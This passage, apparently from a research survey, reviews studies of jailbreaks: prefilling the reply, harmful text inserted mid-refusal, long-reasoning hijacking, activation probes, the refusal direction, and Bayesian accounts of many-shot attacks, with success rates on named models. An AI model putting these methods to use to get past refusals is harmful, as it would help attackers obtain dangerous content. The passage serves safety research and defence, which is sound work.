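If the start of the reply has a special role, words placed there should have more effect than the same words in the user's message. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 32 open models from 13 families in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* They put the same text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply. The two versions differed only in whether the text came before or after the special tokens that end the user's turn and open the assistant's.

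The text raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 percentage points when it came at the end of the user's message and the models reasoned first, and by 5.0 points when they answered directly. When it came at the start of the reply, it raised the rate by 34.6 and 41.4 points, respectively. Only a few tokens separate the two positions, so distance is unlikely to explain the gap. A better explanation is that the format marked the text in the reply as the models' own. However, the text imitated a model's reasoning and would have read oddly in a user's message, so text written to suit that position might have narrowed the gap.

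Reasoning gave some protection here too. When their reasoning began with a stronger version of the text, nine reasoning models produced unsafe reasoning for 26.0% of requests on one benchmark, but unsafe final answers for only 16.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models through their public interfaces. The table gives their results on AdvBench.

| Model | Without the text | With the text as an opening |
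|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also had low rates, but their interfaces may have treated the text as a finished message instead of an opening to continue. Claude's interface supported prefilling, so its result is more informative.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is hard to compare with the collapse of Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, because the openings were very different. Those used on Sonnet 4.5 only expressed an intention to comply, while those used on Sonnet 4 contained the beginning of a harmful answer. Sonnet 4.5 may be more robust, or its test may have been easier.

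### Harmful text later in the response

All the prefilling tests so far disturb the reply at its start, so they can't show whether the start is the only weak point. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports an experiment that disturbs the reply later. The researchers cut off a normal refusal at a random point, sometimes after a long stretch of it, then added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

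Starting the response with harmful text succeeded more than 75% of the time for both Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues also used. Longer openings generally worked better, but 10 tokens were often enough to turn a refusal into a harmful continuation.

A further comparison used two versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, one with extra training on plain refusals and one trained to refuse after a harmful opening of 50 tokens. The table gives the success rates when the harmful text came at the start of the reply and when it came after part of a refusal.

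| Length of harmful text | Plain refusals: at the start | Plain refusals: after part of a refusal | Recovery training: at the start | Recovery training: after part of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 75.3% | 76.6% | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| 75 tokens | 81.6% | 83.6% | 13.2% | 27.6% |
| 100 tokens | 84.3% | 85.8% | 20.9% | 34.3% |

In the version trained on plain refusals, the position of the harmful text made almost no difference, and having already started to refuse gave the model no measurable protection. The version trained to recover from harmful openings was much safer in both positions, but the training worked best when the harmful text came at the start of the reply, as it had during training.

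The scoring again favours the attack, counting it as a success if the next 50 tokens contain no stock refusal phrase. A model that has just apologised may not apologise again, even if it says nothing harmful. This could inflate the success rates after a partial refusal more than those at the start, and might hide some of the protection a partial refusal gives. The rates also average over all the points where the refusal was cut off, so they don't show whether harmful text works as well after 200 tokens of refusal as after 20.

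These results count against the idea that the first few tokens determine the rest of a reply. They are compatible with the narrower claim that safety training mainly changes the model's predictions for those tokens. If training left the later predictions nearly the same as the base model's, little would stop the model from continuing harmful text that appears later. The start of a reply would then matter in ordinary use because that is where the model normally begins to refuse or comply, but harmful text would be dangerous wherever it appeared.

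The experiment always put the harmful text right before the model's continuation, so the most recent words may just have the most influence. One could test this by adding more of the refusal after the harmful text and seeing which of the two the model continues.

### Shallow safety or ordinary continuation

A sceptic could say that prefilling reveals nothing about safety training. Language models continue text, so a reply that has begun to comply will probably keep complying, just as one that has begun in French will probably continue in French. The refusal openings support this view, because they worked on base models that had never been trained to refuse.

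The survey by Struppek and colleagues adds support because it includes base models. The table compares success rates within five tries, again using the best type of opening for each model. Qwen3 14B can reason before answering, but its aligned version did not do so here.

| Model | Base, no opening | Base, with opening | Aligned, no opening | Aligned, with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 88.3% | 67.0% | 93.3% |
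| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 89.4% | 36.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53.6% | 89.9% | 23.5% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.5% | 89.4% | 3.9% | 89.4% |

Openings greatly increased the success rate in base models, which had no safety training to get around. A base model given only a request may write something other than an answer, such as more questions, and an opening makes an answer the natural continuation. Openings probably help aligned models in the same way, so part of their effect is unrelated to safety.

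But the same figures also fit shallow safety alignment. The aligned versions of Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 14B were much safer than their base models without an opening, but the difference disappeared with one. What they had learned about refusing gave no visible protection once the reply had begun to comply. The test could have missed some protection, because five tries with the most effective type of opening push every model towards 90%, which would hide a moderate difference. Comparing single attempts, or the aligned and base models' probabilities at each position, would be more sensitive.

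The two explanations are compatible. By default, a language model continues a reply in the way it began, and shallow safety alignment is the claim that standard training hasn't taught it to make an exception for harmful replies. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why it hasn't. People who write example conversations rarely write a reply that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

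Training can change whether a model continues a harmful response, which is evidence against the sceptic's view that continuation explains everything. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had been trained to break off harmful replies. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never did.

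They also found that many models refused, without any training, when the assistant header was inserted partway through a harmful reply, as if a new turn were beginning. For Claude Sonnet 4, where they could only approximate this by adding an extra assistant message, the refusal rate returned to at least 90% at every depth. The harmful text was still in the context, so the model had been able to respond to it all along. Similarly, some reasoning models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. In both cases, the model refused at a boundary in the format, where it started a new piece of text and no longer had to continue the old one.

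## Measurements of token probabilities and internal activations

Prefilling tests record only what a model writes after a given opening, so researchers have to infer where in the response its safety training took effect. They can check this more directly by comparing the probabilities that an aligned model and its base model assign to each next token. They can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce those probabilities.

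### Aligned and base models compared token by token

To test whether safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues used the same 330 harmful requests and answers as in their prefilling test. They gave an aligned model and its base model a request $x$ and the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, written $y_{<k}$. They then computed the KL divergence between the two predictions for the next token:

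$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

In this test, both models receive the same text at every position and generate none of their own, so a difference between them at the fiftieth token can't come from differences in their earlier output.

For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reply can start only with "Sure" or with "I", the first word of a refusal. If the base model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the aligned model 1% and 99%, the divergence is about 2.2. If, further into the harmful answer, the base model gives two possible next words 95% and 5%, and the aligned model gives them 93% and 7%, the divergence is only about 0.004.

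This is the most direct evidence for shallow safety alignment because it compares the models' predictions instead of inferring them from a few sampled replies. It also fits the prefilling results, in which aligned models usually continued a harmful answer once it had begun.

Part of the pattern may be unrelated to safety, however. A reply can begin with many different words, but in the middle of a sentence there are often only one or two likely next words, and almost any two models would agree on them. Further training of any kind could therefore make models diverge most at the start of a reply. Measuring the same curve on harmless answers would show how much of the effect is specific to refusals.

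A low divergence can also add up over a long answer. If the aligned model gave every token 5% less probability than the base model did, a particular 300-token answer would become almost five million times less likely. But this would offer little protection, since the model could give the same help in other words.

### How fine-tuning undoes refusals

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned an aligned model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 100 examples of harmful answers and recorded the effect at each token position. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

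At the start of this training, the model's errors were much larger for the first few tokens of the harmful answers than for later ones. The gradients, which determine how far each step moves the model's parameters, were also much larger there. The arithmetic of the training objective explains why these go together. If the model gives the target token a probability $p$, its error is $-\ln p$, and the gradient with respect to that token's score, the number the model converts into a probability, has size

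$$1-p$$

An aligned model might give the opening of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, which produces an error of 6.9 and a gradient of almost 1. If it gives a later token a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11 and the gradient is 0.1. The first few gradient steps therefore mostly raise the probability of the harmful opening.

After a few steps of fine-tuning, the model's predictions had moved furthest from the original's at the early tokens. This time the researchers measured the divergence on the fine-tuned model's own answers, so the curve describes replies it would actually give. The result suggests that a small change near the start of a reply was enough to remove most refusals. Training also changed the later predictions, though by less, so the result doesn't prove that the early changes alone removed the refusals. A stricter test would change only the early predictions and count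 the harmful replies.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* applies similar reasoning to safety training. If a base model strongly tends to stay consistent with the preceding text, its predictions late in a response have small gradients, so safety training will mainly change the early ones.

### Models with deeper effects

Other training methods produce different curves. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured how much training reduced the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers:

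$$\delta(t)=\ln P_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln P_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Three open models with their refusals removed were trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, $\delta$ averaged 3.3 with standard direct preference optimization (DPO) and 9.0 with the paper's staged version, which orders the pairs from easy to hard.

The standard method's effect of 3.3 is already large, although the paper presents this method as the shallow one. This effect makes each token about 27 times less likely, even well after the point where a refusal usually appears. That fits Qi and colleagues' view that alignment is often shallow because training rarely penalises a model for continuing a harmful answer. DPO gives the model complete unsafe answers to avoid, so it also lowers the probability of their later tokens.

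These numbers aren't directly comparable with a KL divergence, since $\delta$ covers only one token at each position and doesn't show which other tokens gained the probability it lost. The 200 answers also came from the same collection as the training data, so the models may have learned to avoid that style of answer more than harmful content in general.

*ShallowDefend* studied models that assess a request, commit to a written decision, and then reply. It compared a trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. The divergence between the two was spread over the early part of the response, peaked around where the decision normally comes, and then faded. The paper concludes that training moved the safety effect from the opening words to the assessment and decision.

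The measurement supports that conclusion less well than it seems. To score every model on the same tokens, the researchers used a reply from an ordinary chat model that had been given no such instructions. That reply contains no assessment or decision. The peak appears where the trained model would usually write its decision, but the reply has other text there.

The paper's interventions are more convincing. The researchers replaced the model's written decision, then let it generate the reply. A forced decision to refuse made even the untrained models safe in all 104 test conversations. A forced decision to comply made the untrained models mostly unsafe, while the trained models stayed far safer. Training had therefore changed how the models replied as well as which decision they wrote.

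The protection still weakened with depth. When harmful text followed a forced refusal, a few tokens of it removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, but the trained Qwen3 model soon did little better than its untrained version.

A reasoning model in *SAVeR²* (2026) showed no such fading. After the model was trained to reason about safety, its predictions stayed far from the base model's throughout a safety dataset, including in the final answers, but close to them on general data. The general data provide a kind of control that the original comparison lacked. But a model that has learned a new way of reasoning will differ from its base model at many points, and the size of those differences doesn't show how much safer each one made it.

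### What activations can reveal

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can relate hidden states to the model's behaviour in several ways, and these methods support different conclusions.

The simplest evidence linking an internal quantity to behavior is correlation. If the quantity falls as the context grows and refusals also become rarer, the two may be linked, but a third factor could be causing both.

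A linear probe is a classifier trained on hidden states with known labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless". It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts the sum into the probability of a label. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups. The probe could still be using something that correlates with harm in the probe's training data, such as writing style, and the model itself may not use that information.

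Before the model had written anything, the best probe in *SafeDepth* (2026) had a 94.6% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous inside the model and still led to a harmful answer.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe what the model does. This can establish that a component affects behaviour, but it can't by itself show that a long context or a jailbreak works through the same component, because other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour.

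### Probes at the assistant header

Zhang and colleagues used probes to test whether a model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text deep into a response. They cut assistant responses off at 500 tokens and sampled them every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples and 60,000 test examples. At each point they recorded the hidden state of the last response token, then temporarily inserted the assistant header and recorded the hidden state there.

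Probes at the inserted header correctly classified over 99.5% of the test examples in models from several families. Probes at the last response token did substantially worse at every layer. Always answering "harmless" would have been correct for about 67% of the examples.

The role name inside the header, such as "assistant", often gave the best results. Other special tokens from the header also worked well, but a plain line break did much worse. In one Llama model, harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the prompt and became easier to separate at the header as the response grew. This is probably because many of the prompts disguised their purpose, and a long answer gives more evidence of harm than a disguised question.

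A probe could have reached the high accuracy partly by learning to recognise one GPT model's style. The paper describes its training data inconsistently, but according to its appendix, all the harmful responses came from one jailbroken GPT model and the harmless ones from two public datasets. The long harmful openings in the prefilling tests also came from a jailbroken GPT model, so near-perfect detection in those tests doesn't rule out this explanation.

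A test on text that the models wrote themselves is more informative. With Gemma 2 9B, probing the header every 25 tokens reduced the success rate of four jailbreak attacks from over 50% to 2%. The probe raised false alarms on at most 1.8% of questions in each of eight harmless test sets. Gemma wrote both the harmful and the harmless replies, so the source of the text can't explain this result.

### Detecting harm without refusing

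In the prefilling tests, re-inserting the header also made many models refuse. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B stopped a harmful answer after 500 tokens, on four public sets of harmful requests.

| Check after 500 tokens | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Header re-inserted | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Model asked whether its answer was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
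| Probe at the header | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, whose activations outsiders can't read, re-inserting the header restored refusals to above 95% after 500 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues infer that aligned models represent harm internally throughout a response but do not act on it until something triggers a reassessment. In Gemma 2, they found that features associated with refusal were almost inactive during a harmful answer and became active at the inserted header. They illustrated this with one prompt, using an analysis tool built for the base model.

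A more cautious reading is that the header makes the model assess the text anew. The hidden state at the header depends on all the text before it, and safety training has repeatedly paired this position with the choice between answering and refusing. The hidden state at the last token of an unfinished sentence instead helps predict the next word. On this reading, the model may not have assessed the harmful text as a whole until it reached the header.

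The third row of the table shows that asking a direct question about the answer worked even better than re-inserting the header, although the question also suggests that something might be wrong. It caused false alarms on 20.6% of harmless requests with alarming wording, compared with 6.2% for the re-inserted header.

Other results suggest that ordinary response tokens do carry some sign of harm. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained probes on the first few tokens a model generates after a harmful opening, and the probes detected that the model was about to continue it. The pattern they used had little in common with the one that controls refusal. The opening had made the refusal pattern look as it does for harmless text, but the pattern the probes used remained.

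A probe can therefore detect harmful text even when the model does not refuse. This was also true of a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, where re-inserting the header restored refusals less reliably but the probe still identified nearly all the harmful text. The evidence supports the limited claim that information about harm remains available deep into a reply and is unusually effective at changing the reply at the start of a turn. It is still unclear whether the model uses that information in the middle of an answer.

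### The refusal direction and long reasoning

Research on ordinary chat models in 2024 found that a single pattern in the activations largely controls refusal. To find it, researchers average the hidden states for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract. Scaled to length one, the difference is the refusal direction $v$. The refusal component of a new hidden state $h$ is its projection onto that direction:

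$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert},\qquad R=h\cdot v$$

Each $\mu$ is an average hidden state. A high $R$ means that, along this one direction, the current state resembles the typical state after a harmful request.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, used this measure to study an attack in which a model reasons at length about something harmless before it responds to a harmful request. They first tested s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The last condition also changed the wording of the prompt, so the rise from 51% to 80% may not be due to length alone.

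The full attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests to four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Those tests had no matching condition with short reasoning, so they don't show how much the length of the reasoning contributed.

Zhao and colleagues made the internal measurements on Qwen3 14B. They first checked that the model's refusal direction affects its behaviour. Removing the direction from the activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

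They then put the same puzzle before every request and cut the model's reasoning about it to six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. For harmful requests, the refusal component at the last token fell consistently as the reasoning got longer, especially in the later layers. It changed little for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. The researchers call this refusal dilution, meaning that harmless text weakens the internal refusal signal until the model no longer refuses.

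The refusal component stayed stable for harmless requests, which suggests that long reasoning didn't simply disturb all the activations. However, harmless requests have low refusal components by construction, so theirs could not fall as far. The experiment also made the context longer and put more text between the request and the point of measurement, and can't separate the two effects. A run with 47,000 tokens of ordinary prose would help show whether reasoning matters.

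### Attention as a possible cause

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a cause in the model's attention. They divided the last token's attention to the harmful request by its attention to the puzzle in the prompt. This ratio fell as the reasoning got longer, mainly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40. The request and the puzzle stayed the same, so the ratio would not have changed if longer reasoning had reduced attention to both by the same proportion. The measurements covered only 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, a small part of the range over which the refusal component fell.

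Chen and colleagues found a related shift in safety classifiers, where attention moved from the unsafe passage to harmless filler as they added more filler. When they instead lengthened the text with copies of the unsafe passage, total attention to unsafe text was higher than in the short version. The shift in these classifiers was therefore caused by the amount of competing text, not by length itself.

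To test whether attention affects refusal, Zhao and colleagues identified the 60 heads whose attention to the request fell most clearly as length increased. Switching off six of them reduced the refusal component more than switching off six random heads did. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

This shows that the selected heads help maintain the refusal component, but not that long reasoning weakens refusal through these heads. To test that, researchers would need to restore the heads' attention to the request in a long context and see whether refusals return. The experiment also measured the refusal component rather than the share of harmful replies, so the evidence that the component affects behaviour comes from the earlier test of the direction.

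More reasoning does not always make a model refuse less. With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. The test had only 50 requests, so these rates differ by two to four requests and show no steady trend. The effort setting also may not control the length of the reasoning exactly. In the padding tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b became much safer with more reasoning. The difference may depend on what the model reasons about, since reasoning about a request can expose its purpose, whereas reasoning about an unrelated puzzle adds text that competes with the request.

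The refusal direction may also only partly capture how reasoning models refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing such a direction increased harmful compliance in four reasoning models, but that it was harder to separate from their general abilities than in ordinary chat models. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that refusal in one model depended on both the activations and the written reasoning. Reasoning that already leaned towards refusal partly counteracted changes to the activations. A reasoning model may therefore be further from complying than a fall in the refusal component alone suggests.

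### Where reasoning models settle on an answer

In a reasoning model, the idea that the opening decides the outcome could apply to the first token of the reasoning or to the first token of the final answer.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the hidden state of the first reasoning token in four open models. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, against 50% for guessing. The first word itself was almost useless as a predictor. Probes applied to the prompt found a signal that was weak for most of its length and rose sharply near the end.

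They also stopped the reasoning after its first 20% and sampled several final answers from there. The answers almost always agreed with one another. Using $q$ for the share of refusals, they measured disagreement as

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for full agreement. The average was below 0.2, about the value for a 95-to-5 split. Many passages in which the reasoning seemed to change its mind came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

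Later reasoning thus had little influence on these models' decisions, but the first few words didn't necessarily cause them either. The prompt may have determined both the early activations and the final answer. Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, which supports this explanation. The first fifth of a long chain of reasoning can also run to hundreds of tokens, far more than a few words.

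Interventions give better evidence that the first position matters. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. The refusal signals in each pair were partly similar while the models processed a harmful request, but the reasoning model's signal dropped sharply at the first token it generated. The researchers then intervened at that position in two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of replies that were harmful.

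| Change | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One safety-related token starts the reasoning | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Refusal direction added at the first token | 15.0% | 7.4% |
| Specially trained token just before the reasoning | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Token trained the same way, placed before the user's prompt | 64.9% | 41.9% |

The last two rows are strong evidence that the token's position matters, since the researchers trained both tokens with the same data and settings. The effect was weaker against jailbreaks. On one set of disguised requests, the trained token reduced harmful replies only from about 50% to about 25%.

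In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) locate the failure at the end of the reasoning instead. They probed several reasoning models, including the same 7B and 8B models, and found that the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning. In poorly aligned models it then dropped abruptly at the tokens that close the reasoning and lead into the answer, while well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Switching off about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they worked against refusal, reduced harmful replies to below 10%.

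The two accounts conflict, since a signal that collapses at the first reasoning token should not still be high near the last. They probably differ because they used different measures. Yin and colleagues trained their probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may have detected a harmful subject, which is present throughout the reasoning, more than an inclination to refuse. The other measure used refusal directions taken from the related chat models, which may not apply to text that reads like reasoning. Each group's interventions changed behaviour, so both the start and the end of the reasoning can affect the outcome, even if neither signal measures refusal cleanly.

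## Mathematical accounts of why context changes behaviour

Measurements of probabilities and activations can show where a model's behaviour changes, but not why one context changes it and another doesn't. To explain this, some theorists treat the context as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, so that examples of bad behaviour make more of it likely. Others ask why safety training has so little effect on a reply that has already started to comply.

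### A model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of two hypothetical models, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Their framework, behaviour expectation bounds, scores every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's alignment is the expected score of its next sentence.

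Let $w$ be the weight of the badly behaved part before the model has read anything. The probability of a text $s$ is then

$$P(s)=w\,P_{\text{bad}}(s)+(1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}(s)$$

In an aligned model $w$ is tiny. A prompt changes it, depending on how probable each part makes that prompt. If $w_s$ is the weight of the bad part after the prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w_s}{1-w_s}=\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s)}{P_{\text{good}}(s)}$$

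A prompt that is far more probable under the bad part than under the rest of the model can push $w_s$, the bad part's weight, close to 1. The model then behaves almost exactly as the bad part would.

The proof needs two more assumptions. First, the bad part's average behaviour score must be at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. Second, the two parts must stay distinguishable as sentences are drawn from the bad part. For each new sentence, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the bad part to its probability under the other part must be at least $\beta$ on average. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad part by roughly $e^{\beta}$.

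Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

Suppose $w$ is one in a billion, $\beta$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of $w$.

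The theorem proves that such prompts exist, but it does not imply that long prompts are dangerous in general. The chance of bad behaviour grows with length only for prompts built by sampling text from the bad part. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most prompts built this way elicit bad behaviour if they are long enough. A long prompt typical of the good part would instead make the model safer, and text equally probable under both parts would have no effect at any length.

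Three extensions cover common defences. With a protective instruction at the start, the attacker needs a longer text, but the extra length grows only in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good part, so the user needs more bad text to outweigh them. Generating $n$ replies and keeping the best one adds $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences to the text the attacker needs, which is less than half a sentence for 100 replies when $\beta$ is 10.

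Nobody can extract the badly behaved part of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and using its sentences as prompts for the original. They estimated from how the two models' predictions converged that the original would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. A default protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. Being disagreeable is a much milder failure than giving dangerous instructions, so the test supports the mechanism more than it supports the estimate for serious harm.

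The theorem's most demanding assumption is that $P(s)$ never falls below $w\,P_{\text{bad}}(s)$, however long the text is. This follows from the mixture formula because neither term can be negative. A model would violate the assumption if it gave each further bad sentence half the probability that the bad part gives it. After 30 sentences, its probability for the whole text would be about a billionth of the bad part's, and the ratio would eventually fall below any fixed $w$. The theorem would not apply to that model, even though it never gives bad behaviour a probability of zero. The limit therefore applies to models that behave like fixed mixtures, and training that makes a model keep reducing the probability of bad sentences relative to the bad part could in principle avoid it.

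### Examples as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, use similar reasoning to predict how quickly a model picks up a pattern from examples. Their law gives the probability of the next matching answer after $n$ examples:

$$p(n)=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

The priors, $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$, are the weights the model gives the pattern and the alternatives before it sees any examples. The per-example likelihoods, $P_+$ and $P_-$, are the probabilities of one example under the pattern and under the alternatives. The learning efficiency, $K$, sets how much evidence each example provides, so one example counts as two when $K=2$.

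The derivation treats all the examples as identical and independent. It also assumes that they affect the next answer only by changing the weights of the patterns. After $n$ examples, the odds in favour of the pattern are

$$\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}\left(\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)^{Kn}$$

In an invented case, each bad example is twice as likely under a "bad assistant" pattern as under a "good assistant" pattern, and $K$ is 1, so every bad example doubles the odds of the bad pattern. The table shows the weight of the bad pattern for two priors.

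| Bad examples | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.2% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |

It takes ten examples to overcome the larger prior and twenty to overcome the smaller one. Safety training that made the bad pattern a thousand times less likely at the start would therefore raise the number of examples needed by only ten, or by twenty if $K$ were 0.5.

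These weights differ from compliance rates. If a particular bad answer has a probability of 0.3 under the good pattern and 0.6 under the bad one, shifting all the weight to the bad pattern raises the model's probability of giving that answer only from 0.3 to 0.6.

### Tests of the Bayesian law

Arora and colleagues first trained small models on artificial text from five random generators with different statistics, so that they could check the fitted numbers against the truth. The generators contributed equally to the training text, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. Longer examples carried more information, and the fitted $K$ generally rose with their length.

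They then compared the law with the power law from the many-shot experiments, the bounded version of that power law, and a logistic curve. They also fitted all four formulas to seven aligned models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the typical error of each formula divided by the average value it was meant to predict, so lower is better.

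| Formula | Artificial text, all points | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% | Seven aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

All four laws fit about equally well when they have all the data. The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but this advantage depended on making several likelihoods share one value, as the version in the table does. Without that simplification, its error in the second column rose to 0.182, the highest of all. Good predictions from this law are therefore not strong evidence that models reason in a Bayesian way, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that they do.

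The law is more useful for separating how likely the bad pattern is at the start (its prior) from how well the model knows it. Safety training might change either. In the artificial setting, a little extra training on text from one generator sharply changed the priors but left the model's knowledge of the other four generators mostly intact. Further training eroded that knowledge too, though this took more training in larger models. DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, affected more of the model's knowledge, and all four formulas then fitted less well.

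Arora and colleagues made the same comparison between Llama 3.1 8B Base and its aligned version, using harmful requests and three sets of personality questions. Alignment lowered the prior of the unsafe behaviours but did not make them harder to learn from context. With enough examples, the weight of the bad pattern still reached its ceiling in both models. Anil and colleagues similarly found that safety training raised the intercept of the power law but did not change its exponent.

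Such a curve can overstate the practical danger. In experiments by Kim, Lee and colleagues, the same aligned model almost never complied, even as harmful answers became more probable.

### When each example adds less

The Bayesian law and the power law predict different effects from a defence. Raising the power law's intercept multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, while lowering the Bayesian law's prior adds a fixed number. The difference matters most when the attacker already needs hundreds of examples.

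Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a compromise in which every example counts as evidence but later ones add less. Their formula for the log-odds of the pattern after $n$ examples can be written as

$$\ln(\text{odds})=b+g\,n^{r}+a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, $g$ is the strength of the evidence, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later examples count for less. The last term represents activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations with strength $m$. Steering acts like a change to the prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the number of examples.

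Without steering, the pattern becomes the likelier one at

$$n^*=\left(\frac{-b}{g}\right)^{1/r}$$

If $r=0.5$ and a prior of 1 in 1,000 requires 10 examples, lowering the prior to 1 in 1,000,000 doubles $-b$ and raises the number of examples fourfold, to 40. In this case the defence multiplies the number of examples the attacker needs, as it does under the power law.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with up to 128 yes-or-no answers that displayed traits such as narcissism. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples at which the model switched, with a correlation of 0.97.

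Those figures are impressive for a formula with four fitted parameters, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers held out steering strengths that lay among the ones they used for fitting, and they tested on the same questions. In the main experiments, every example matched the target trait, so the results don't show how the model would handle contrary examples or irrelevant text.

### Autoregressive consistency

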